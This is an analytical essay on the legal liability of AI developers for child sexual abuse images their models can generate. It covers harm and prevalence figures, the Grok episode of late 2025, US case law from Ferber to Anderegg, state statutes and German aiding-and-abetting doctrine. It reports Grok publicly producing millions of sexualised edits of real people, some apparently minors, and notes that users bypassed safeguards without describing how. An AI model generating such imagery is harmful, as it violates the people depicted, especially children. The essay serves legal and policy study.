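# Legal liability of AI developers for child sexual abuse images their models can generate

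## Background: the images, the companies involved and the kinds of liability

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which older statutes call "child pornography", means sexual images of children. For most of the history of these laws, the images at issue were made with cameras. Generative image models can now create such pictures and videos from a written request or an existing photograph. Older law seldom had to address whether the company that built or offered the software used to make an image is responsible for it, along with the person who requested it. The answer depends on what the image shows, what the company knew and did, and which body of law a prosecutor, victim or regulator uses.

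### Four kinds of image

A camera-made image records the sexual abuse or sexual posing of a child. Making it wrongs the child, and every new copy exposes that child again, so few people dispute banning such images. A morphed image puts a real, identifiable child into a sexual scene that never happened. One way to produce it is nudification, the use of software to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. A morphed image can be made without anyone touching the child, but people who know her will recognise her, and it injures her privacy and reputation.

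A wholly synthetic image depicts no identifiable child, even if it looks exactly like a photograph. A ban on photorealistic synthetic images therefore has to be justified on other grounds, such as that police cannot tell them from records of real abuse, or that they encourage offenders. The first ground does not apply to drawings, cartoons and manga-style pictures, because investigators will not mistake them for photographs.

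The main legal distinction varies by country. In Britain, it is whether an image looks like a photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds CSAM online and has it removed, explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that UK law treats a generated image as a photograph if nobody can tell the difference. A separate statute covers non-photographic images. In the United States, where constitutional protection of speech limits what Congress may ban, it matters far more whether a real child was involved.

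A "wholly synthetic" image depicts no real child, but the model that generated it may have been trained on images of real children being abused. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM before its compilers cleaned it, and that early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material.

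### Harm to real children

The same review sorts the known and potential harms into seven categories. The evidence is strongest where the image shows a real child. Offenders use AI tools to make new images of children whose abuse already circulates, so a child who was removed from an abusive home long ago becomes a victim again. They also make abuse images from innocent photographs on social media. Others use fabricated images to blackmail children for money or for real sexual pictures. Among reports of financial sextortion that described the offender's tactics, 11% involved fabricated imagery of the child. Some perpetrators are children. In a survey by Thorn, the US child-safety organisation where Portnoff works, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children.

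More victims are coming forward. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made without AI.

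Two further harms arise regardless of who the images depict. Police lose time working out whether a photorealistic image shows a real child in danger, and a commercial market has developed for custom images and purpose-built models.

The remaining two categories, normalisation and a "gateway" into offending, concern the viewer, and the research on them is thin. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which heavier users of CSAM were more likely to seek contact with children, but an association among people already offending cannot show which caused which. Some studies of whole populations have found that wider access to pornography accompanied fewer sexual offences, though these too rest on natural experiments that are hard to interpret. A few philosophers have argued on such grounds that images involving no real child might divert people from abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject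 this argument, saying that the claim of harmlessness is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That may be the right burden of proof for child-protection policy, but an American court reviewing a restriction on speech would normally place the burden on the government, so the weakness of this evidence matters for wholly synthetic images.

### How much of it there is

No one knows how many such images exist. The two main series of figures count what reaches two organisations.

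The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records that the foundation's analysts confirmed 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 the year before. These reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos. Desmarais (2026) reports in Euronews that the total number of files rose by 14%. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by roughly a third. The foundation links the change partly to the release of several open-source video models. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

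The number of AI-generated still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (the Internet Watch Foundation's own page for that year gives 4,586). AI material remains a small part of the whole. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of every kind. The totals also depend on where the analysts choose to look, and they would record an AI image as a photograph if it were realistic enough to fool them.

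The American figures are much larger and easier to misread. US companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Of these, 1.5 million had some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before.

Most of that increase has nothing to do with AI-made images. Amazon made 1,098,047 of the reports, for possible matches it found when scanning public web data before training its models. Its staff later reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives.

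NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the remainder. More than 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt. Another 145,000 involved users who put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool without a text prompt. These three groups make up NCMEC's figure of 182,000 for people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, and the third accounts for four-fifths of it. A further 133,000 reports did not make AI's role clear.

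Two other NCMEC figures measure the harm more directly. Its staff have labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since January 2023, while the companies that submitted files flagged only about 11,000. It also knows of more than 275 identified children whom offenders directly victimised with such material in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender had direct access to the child.

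### From dataset to user

Several parties are usually involved in producing an AI-generated image. A dataset compiler gathers training images or a list of links to them. A developer trains a model on those images and is the first to release it or offer access to it. A fine-tuner trains that model further on a smaller set, which can change what it produces. A hosting site stores models for others to download. A deployer offers a model to the public in an app or service, and a user types the request. Here, "provider" means a developer, fine-tuner or deployer where the difference does not matter.

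How much each company can see and stop depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, which handle every request and output, so the provider can keep records, block requests, close accounts or quickly withdraw a feature. It can also report to the authorities, though these reports vary in usefulness. NCMEC named twelve companies, including xAI, because most of their 2025 reports lacked the information needed to tell where the offence had occurred. It noted that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

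Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on a private computer. The developer then cannot see what users make or recall the copies. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that no central authority can restrict a model's use after download, and that users can undo its safeguards. The developer's influence comes before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release it. A site that hosts the model can read its description and take the file down, but it does not see the images either. If a deployer builds an app on the model and runs it on its own servers, the deployer can see what users make.

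### Four routes to liability

A company can itself commit an offence. Criminal statutes forbid making, possessing and distributing CSAM, and a company whose servers generate an image and post it publicly has arguably done all three. The required mental state, meaning what the defendant must have known, intended or disregarded, is harder to establish because an automated system produces the image before any employee sees it. Some legislatures have responded by creating offences that cover the image-making tool itself.

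If the user is the offender, a prosecutor may instead accuse the company of aiding and abetting, which means helping another person commit a crime. Almost any general-purpose tool helps some criminals, so courts usually look for more than a company's awareness that some people misuse its product. The dispute is then about how specific the company's knowledge was and whether it meant to help.

Under civil law, a child whose image someone has altered can sue the AI company for compensation, for example on the ground that it was careless or that its product was defective. She has to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities. Victims have already sued over Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. In the United States, a statute called Section 230 may block such claims, because it shields online services from most liability for information provided by others.

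Finally, regulators can enforce duties that apply whether or not anyone has committed a crime or filed a suit. These may require a company to assess risks, take safety measures or handle personal data lawfully. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who was investigating Grok, that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The Commissioner disagreed in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), finding that the companies were responsible for what Grok did with people's images because they had developed, deployed and hosted it as a business. The same dispute over whether users or companies are responsible arises on all four routes to liability.

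### The Grok episode

Most of the current cases arise from events in a few weeks of December 2025 and January 2026. xAI and the social network X have had the same parent company since March 2025. People could use Grok's image tools by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread on X, where it replied publicly; through a private Grok chat inside X; or through Grok's separate app and website. xAI had let users edit images through the public account since the spring of 2025, and in July it introduced Grok Imagine, a new model that was better at preserving a real person's face. Fortune (2026) notes that the tool came with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

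On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Users began asking Grok to undress the women and children in photographs or put them in swimwear. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned of the problem on 28 December, and they blamed "adversarial users" who bypassed the safeguards. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

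Grok's image output peaked after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 8 January, X limited image creation by the @Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, as DW reported, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also announced location-based blocks on some image generation. Neither change covered the separate app and website. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, found that the share of @Grok's images showing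 people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10% by mid-January. The app and website could still produce far more explicit material, and on 19 January the group was still finding images there of people it suspected were minors.

Three studies tried to measure what had happened. The earliest, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), was also written for AI Forensics. It covers 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for content. Google's Gemini model estimated each person's age and how much they were wearing. It classed 53% of the images as "minimal attire" and 2% as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, a cut-off that includes some adults. Bouchaud then checked that 2% by hand and identified 30 images of young or very young girls and women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. The collection was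 not exhaustive, and most of it predates the peak.

The estimate of three million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the calculation. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which scales up to 3,002,712, and 101 of those appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338. Because the second estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if every label was right.

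Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

None of these figures is a count of illegal images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate treated an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An image of a child in a bikini meets that test but may not meet a statutory definition of CSAM. The studies do show that Grok publicly produced many sexualised images of apparent children. 29% of the sampled images of children were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

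The companies have not supplied a better number. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for one, X Corp. replied that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. For the separate app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown.

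## When a computer-generated image is illegal in the United States

In the United States, whether an image from Grok or any other image generator is illegal depends first on whether it shows a real child and, if not, on whether it is obscene. This also matters to AI companies, because a prosecutor will struggle to accuse a company of helping with an offence that no user committed. The courts settled most of the rules in cases about film reels and photographs, and judges must now apply them to image generators.

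The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress and the states from abridging "the freedom of speech", which includes pictures and films. The amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children. The Supreme Court has given a different reason for each exception, and only the obscenity exception readily applies to a wholly synthetic image.

### Obscenity and the privacy of the home

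Obscenity has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- Judged by the standards of the community today, an ordinary person would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct, of a kind that the applicable law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
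- The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM* points out that a legislature cannot simply declare all AI-generated CSAM obscene, because a jury has to apply the obscenity test to each particular work. Most of it probably is obscene. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Douek and Stamos about some exceptions. Appeals courts have suggested that a generated image of older-looking teenagers in apparently consensual sex might not be obscene. A journalistic image of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone might not be obscene either, because it has serious value.

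People have a limited right to possess obscene material at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house. It held that the government may not dictate what a man "sitting alone in his own house" reads or watches, rejecting Georgia's argument that the state could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. Later cases kept this right narrow, as Judge Lee (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, a federal appeals court decision about AI-generated images. A person may keep obscene films at home, but has no right to import them or carry them across state lines, and nobody has a right to sell them to him.

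### Harm to the child who was filmed

Paul Ferber ran a Manhattan bookshop and sold an undercover officer two films of young boys engaged in sexual acts. A jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a New York law that did not require obscenity. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to decide in 1982 whether a state could ban sexual images of children that were not obscene.

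In *New York v. Ferber*, the Supreme Court held that states can ban child pornography even when it isn't obscene, mainly because of the harm to the child. Filming the child is sexual exploitation, and the film is a permanent record that causes further harm as copies circulate. Sales also give producers a financial reason to abuse more children. The Court weighed these harms against the value of such films, which it considered slight at best. The harms don't depend on whether a community finds the work offensive, so the Court treated child pornography as a separate category from obscenity.

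*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban private possession as well. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court distinguished *Stanley* because Georgia had tried to control what a man thought, while Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs and destroy the market for such pictures. Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing possession would reduce demand. The Court also mentioned evidence that offenders show these images to other children to draw them into sexual activity.

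### The ban on "virtual" images

In 1996 Congress, worried that computers would soon produce convincing child sexual abuse images without using a real child, passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act. The Act extended the federal ban to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the picture was not obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and the case became the main obstacle to banning wholly synthetic images.

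In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), Justice Kennedy wrote the majority opinion striking down this part of the Act. The government could not rely on *Miller*, because the Act applied regardless of community standards or artistic value. Nor could it rely on *Ferber*, because no child is abused in making a virtual image or harmed when others share it. The government offered four other justifications.

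In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, replied that the government cannot ban material fit for adults merely because children might get hold of it. The government also argued that the images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to offend. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse, and held that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban. It left room for the government to return with evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection".

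The government also claimed that it could not eliminate the market for real images while virtual ones remained legal. Kennedy thought it more likely that virtual images would displace real ones if the two were interchangeable, because few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children when a computer could produce the same picture.

Finally, the government argued that if nobody can tell a virtual image from a real one, prosecutors may be unable to convict people who photograph real abuse. Justice Kennedy answered that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

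Two justices who agreed with at least part of the result in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* had reservations on this last point. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if technology ever made cases involving real children impossible to prove. Justice O'Connor thought technology was close to doing that. She would have kept the ban on computer-generated images but limited it to those virtually indistinguishable from images of real children.

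### Congress tries again

Congress responded within a year with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which rewrote the definition of child pornography and created a separate offence based on obscenity.

The definition, in section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code, has three limbs. An image of sexually explicit conduct is child pornography if:

- (A) making it involved a real minor engaging in that conduct;
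- (B) it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable" from, an image of a minor engaging in that conduct; or
- (C) someone created, adapted or modified it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in that conduct.

The constitutionality of limb (B) is in doubt. As Pfefferkorn told Douek and Stamos, Congress borrowed its wording from O'Connor, whose view had not prevailed, and some senators warned at the time that it was as unconstitutional as the old version. Limb (B) does not require obscenity or a real child, so it covers photorealistic images of children who do not exist, though it excludes drawings and cartoons.

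*Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a defence for defendants who can show that no actual minor was used to produce the image. The defence does not apply to morphed images under limb (C). A bill introduced in 2025, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would abolish the defence. Limb (B) would then look much more like the ban that the Supreme Court struck down.

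Nobody had seriously tested limb (B) in court by early 2024, when Pfefferkorn explained why. Until recently, few people could cheaply make an image good enough to meet its terms. Defendants often claimed that a real photograph might be fake, but juries did not believe them. Prosecutors had little reason to risk a ruling against the wording, because offenders usually had real images on the same devices, and those images are far easier to charge. Many defendants also pleaded guilty.

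The obscenity offence, section 1466A, is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge. It covers producing, distributing, receiving or possessing a visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing or cartoon, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor need not exist, but prosecutors must satisfy all three parts of the *Miller* test, which is one reason they seldom used the section. *Ashcroft* protects images that are neither obscene nor made with a real child, but most photorealistic depictions of child abuse would be obscene. CHILD USA's statement that Supreme Court precedent prohibits the criminalisation of synthetic CSAM is therefore too broad.

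The PROTECT Act also made it a crime to advertise, offer or solicit material in a way that presents it as an obscene depiction of a minor or as a sexual image of a real minor. This provision applies even if the material is not what the person claims or does not exist. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Williams* (2008) because the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. Someone who sells synthetic images as photographs of real abuse is therefore guilty whatever the file contains. The ruling did not settle whether limb (B) is constitutional, and it did not allow the government to punish a person for offering lawful virtual images that are accurately described as virtual.

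### Morphed images of real children

Limb (C), which covers morphed images, has held up much better in court than limb (B). The industry association in *Ashcroft* did not challenge an earlier version of limb (C), so the Supreme Court did not rule on it. But Kennedy remarked that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the films in *Ferber*.

Federal appeals courts have built on that remark in decisions collected by CHILD USA. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that such an image necessarily harms the child's reputation and wellbeing. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in *Doe v. Boland* (2012) that morphed images threaten specific children and have almost no value as expression. In *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013), the Ninth Circuit treated them as records of sexual exploitation in their own right, because the false portrayal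 violates the child and the picture's circulation does so again. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit also upheld the ban on morphed images, but for a different reason. It doubted that an image belonged in the *Ferber* category when the body in it was an adult's and no child had been abused to make it, so it relied instead on the ban being a narrow way of protecting the child shown. The distinction matters in principle because *Ferber* was about abuse during production, which a morphed image may not involve, but it has made little difference to defendants so far.

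Limb (C) is limited mostly by its wording. The child must be identifiable and appear to engage in "sexually explicit conduct", which means sexual acts or a lascivious display of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A nude picture does not automatically qualify, and most of Grok's swimwear pictures probably do not.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers part of this gap by making it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI forgeries. According to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), the offences involving minors are easier to prove than those involving adults and carry higher maximum penalties. But these offences concern publication and threats, so they do not cover someone who makes a nude image and keeps it.

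The child pornography statutes also deal weakly with private creation. Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* explains that the bill would let prosecutors charge a person with producing AI-modified CSAM whether or not he meant to distribute it. At present, they can usually charge him with possessing it. The bill would also extend the consequences of a child pornography conviction, such as sex-offender registration, to convictions under section 1466A. NAAG reported that the bill passed the Senate in December 2025 and was still pending in the House in August 2026.

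### *United States v. Anderegg*

The first major test of these rules on AI-generated images began with a tip from Meta in October 2023. An Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children, and had said in messages that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and allege that he ran the model on his own laptop to make hundreds of photorealistic images of young children in sexual poses or sexual acts. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, not all of them CSAM. The government concedes that the charged images do not depict a real child.

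Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A, the obscenity offence, with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. He invoked *Stanley*. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge, holding that the First Amendment protected what Anderegg kept in his home. The judge refused to extend that protection to production and let the other three charges stand. The government appealed.

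On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had moved in interstate commerce. Lee answered that the same was almost certainly true of the film reels in *Stanley*, and that the charge still punished possession at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material involving adults. Lee replied that the decision had depended on where the material was, not on who appeared in it.

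Synthetic CSAM might still have been more like the photographs in *Osborne*, whose possession the state may ban even at home. The government argued that synthetic images help offenders groom children, normalise abuse, sustain the market for real material, and make real cases harder to prove. *Ashcroft* had already rejected these arguments, and Lee noted that the government had brought little new evidence for them. The court said it had "some misgivings", but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents.

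The court held only that the government could not use section 1466A's possession offence against this defendant for material in his home, and did not strike down the section. Anderegg still faces three charges, and none of the allegations has been proved at trial. Generating an obscene image on one's own computer also counts as producing it, which remains a crime under Judge Peterson's ruling. The right to possess would therefore mainly help someone when prosecutors cannot show that he made, received or shared the image.

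Peterson's ruling may not help defendants much outside the home, either. In *United States v. Yener*, decided in January 2026, a federal judge in Florida accepted its reasoning but refused to dismiss a possession charge. According to NAAG, the images came from a phone the defendant had with him at a diner and from a storage unit, neither of which was his home. On that reasoning, a company that generates or stores obscene images on its servers could hardly claim the privacy *Stanley* gives people at home.

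News reports don't make clear whether the government has asked the Supreme Court to review *Anderegg*. Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the Court should at least reconsider its reasoning in *Ashcroft* given the scale of AI-generated CSAM. Calvert (2026), also of the institute, calls on the Court in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI.

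### State laws

States prosecute these offences too, and most have updated their statutes, though counts vary with what they include. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 28 states that had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM by January 2026 (Davis, 2026, *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*). NAAG counts at least 30 by July. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* gives 46, but that includes laws on intimate images of adults. Some states without a new law may cover the same images under older statutes. Missouri, for example, criminalised computer-generated child pornography in 2006.

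Most of the new statutes combine a description of how the image was made with a test of how it looks. Alabama covers images that are "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, meaning that a reasonable person would conclude that the image shows an actual person under 18. Arkansas uses the same phrase. California's wording is looser and covers AI-generated data "depicting what appears to be a person under 18 years of age". North Carolina requires that a reasonable person would believe the image shows an identifiable individual. In 2025, North Dakota instead expanded its definition of "minor" to include a computer-generated representation of one, and extended its possession offence accordingly. Texas and Wyoming have also legislated about training or developing a model to produce such images.

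Terkovich (2025), in *The Emerging Danger of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, surveyed state laws across the country and found few that were effective against AI-generated material. She proposes extending the ordinary child pornography statutes to images that are entirely AI-generated. Many legislatures have now passed similar laws, but these are still subject to the First Amendment. If a state law does not require obscenity or a real child, a defendant with a wholly synthetic image has a strong argument under *Ashcroft*, the 2002 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the phrase "appears to be". The same laws are much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge when prosecutors use them against morphed images, the form in which schoolchildren and their parents are most likely to encounter the problem.

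### Whether *Ashcroft* still makes sense

The best argument for limiting *Ashcroft* is that two of its factual assumptions may no longer hold. The Court decided the case when real and virtual images were usually easy to tell apart. Lee, in a separate opinion that one colleague joined, wrote that the prediction Thomas and O'Connor had made may have come true. Police lose time on synthetic images, and offenders may also disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated images. If such disguises make real cases impossible to prove, a ban on synthetic photographs protects actual children much as the ban in *Osborne* does.

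The other assumption was that virtual images would replace real ones on the market. Kennedy expected this because making them required no child. But image models learn from existing pictures, which have included some CSAM. Lee suggested that demand for synthetic images could therefore increase demand for real ones to train on. The Court's 2002 view that such images are independent of abuse would then no longer hold.

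Defenders of *Ashcroft* can reply that the Court had already considered very realistic images. The government argued that virtual pictures would become indistinguishable from real ones, and the Court rejected the argument on principle, without denying the prediction. Better software makes the government's problem worse, but that does not justify restricting lawful speech. They can add that obscenity law already lets the government punish people who make or share most of this material. A new First Amendment exception would mainly cover images that are not obscene and images that people keep at home, where the case for a ban is weakest.

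The evidence that viewing such images leads to abuse also remains inconclusive. Lee's survey cites a 2021 federal report in which 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But that figure covers only people already convicted, and an earlier report from the same agency concluded that viewing does not by itself cause sex offences in people without other risk factors.

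The training argument does not apply to every model. Colorado Legislative Council Staff note that a model can produce CSAM without any in its training data, by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Even where a dataset did contain illegal images, they may have been a tiny share of it, and it would be difficult to show that a given output derives from any one of them. If legality depended on training data, two identical pictures could have different legal status because of facts the user cannot know. A more natural response is to punish whoever collects abuse images and trains on them, which does not require a new exception for the output.

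The difficulty of proving that an image shows a real child is the stronger reason to revisit *Ashcroft*, but the government has not yet produced the evidence this argument needs. David Thiel, also of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Douek and Stamos in 2024 that the share of images investigators could not classify was small but growing. The tools have improved greatly since. If prosecutors could show that they were losing cases involving real children because of this difficulty, the Supreme Court might accept a narrow ban on photorealistic images, perhaps with a defence for people who can prove that no child was involved. Until it does, lower courts must follow the 2002 decision.

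### Federal law by type of image

The table assumes that the image shows sexually explicit conduct as federal law defines it. State law may differ.

| Type of image | Production | Distribution | Private possession at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-made image of a real child | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal (*Osborne*) |
| Morphed image of an identifiable child | Illegal if the maker intends to distribute it; the ENFORCE Act would remove that condition | Illegal | Illegal; appeals courts have generally upheld the ban |
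| Photorealistic, wholly synthetic, obscene | Illegal under section 1466A | Illegal under section 1466A | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*); unsettled elsewhere |
| Photorealistic, wholly synthetic, not obscene | Within limb (B), but probably protected under *Ashcroft* | Within limb (B), but probably protected, unless offered as real | Within limb (B), but probably protected |
| Drawing or cartoon of a fictional child, obscene | Illegal under section 1466A | Illegal under section 1466A | Probably protected where courts follow *Anderegg* |
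| Drawing or cartoon of a fictional child, not obscene | Protected | Protected, unless offered as real | Protected |

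## Criminal liability for supplying a model that a user misuses

When someone makes an illegal image with a company's model, the user is the obvious defendant. In October 2026 a Pennsylvania shopping-mall worker faced charges after police said he had used Grok to turn a photograph of a teenage girl into CSAM, according to Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026). xAI also blames users, and in July it sued one for allegedly bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

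If a provider is criminally liable for a user's misuse of its model, it is generally as an accessory who aided and abetted the user's crime. Most of the argument is then about the provider's state of mind. A provider who foresaw the misuse and accepted it may be guilty under German law, but American law usually requires more than that.

### How German lawyers assessed the problem

The most detailed treatment of this question is a German paper, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026). It examines who could be guilty when a user generates CSAM, and which facts about the model would change the answer. The team included computer scientists and legal scholars from the University of Passau, and Goger is a senior prosecutor at Bavaria's cybercrime office.

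Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and a list of properties that could vary, such as how the developer released the model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars then applied German law to the resulting scenarios, each pair working separately. The computer scientists compared the answers, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues settled the disagreements in joint meetings. The results are therefore the agreed opinion of four lawyers, which no court has endorsed and with which other German lawyers may disagree.

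In the basic scenario, a developer releases a general-purpose model that makes realistic images and that anyone can download. During training, the developer used state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of CSAM, but the terms of use do not mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model, runs it on his own computer and deliberately generates CSAM. The developer cannot see or prevent this.

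The lawyers agreed that the user commits the main offence, under section 184b of the German Criminal Code, which covers distributing, procuring and possessing child sexual abuse material. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting the user by providing the means. But the developer in this scenario would probably not be convicted, because the lawyers thought aiding and abetting unlikely where up-to-date safeguards had reduced the risk to a level the criminal law tolerates.

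### Accepting a risk and merely being careless

Section 15 of the Criminal Code makes an act criminal only if it is intentional, unless a statute expressly punishes negligence. The child pornography offence does not expressly punish negligence, so a developer who carelessly forgets to test a model has not committed this crime, even if the consequences are serious.

However, German law defines intention broadly enough to include conditional intent. A person has conditional intent if he recognises that a crime may well result from what he does and accepts that outcome, even if he does not want it. If he recognises the danger but genuinely trusts that no crime will result, he is only negligent.

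Suppose two developers release the same untested model for designing furniture catalogues. One seriously believes that nobody will use it to make sexual images. The other expects that some people will, but releases it anyway because testing would delay the launch. The model causes the same harm in both cases, but only the second developer has conditional intent.

A court has to infer this difference from the circumstances. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that technical expertise counts against a defendant. A specialist who knows how people misuse image models will struggle to persuade a court that he trusted that nobody would misuse his own. The European Union's AI Act may have a similar effect, because it requires providers of some models to assess and monitor risks. A proper assessment of an image model should identify CSAM as a risk, and prosecutors could then use it to show what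 the provider knew.

### Why a ban on misuse can count against the provider

Many providers forbid CSAM in their terms of use. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, this doesn't protect them from prosecution and may even help convict them. The terms are a contract between the provider and the user, and breaking them has consequences only in civil law. But a provider who expressly forbids CSAM has shown that it foresaw someone might try to make it. Svenja Wölfel, one of the study's legal scholars, makes the same point in a quote in Haimerl's (2026) report on the study for the University of Passau.

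This argument is persuasive about knowledge but weaker about acceptance, because a provider that bans a practice has at least said that it doesn't accept it. The ban becomes incriminating mainly when the provider does nothing to enforce it, since the provider then knew of the danger and relied on a clause that it had no reason to think offenders would obey. A provider gains little by deleting the clause, because prosecutors can prove its knowledge in other ways.

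Safeguards are important in deciding whether a provider consciously accepted the risk that users would misuse its model. A court may conclude that it did if it had no safeguards or only outdated ones. State-of-the-art safeguards are evidence against that conclusion, even if a determined user defeats them.

The relevant moment for liability is when the user gains access to the model. For a downloadable model, this is the time of download, after which the developer can no longer control the copy. With a hosted model, the user gains access with each request and the provider can update the model at any time, so the safeguards have to be up to date at every request.

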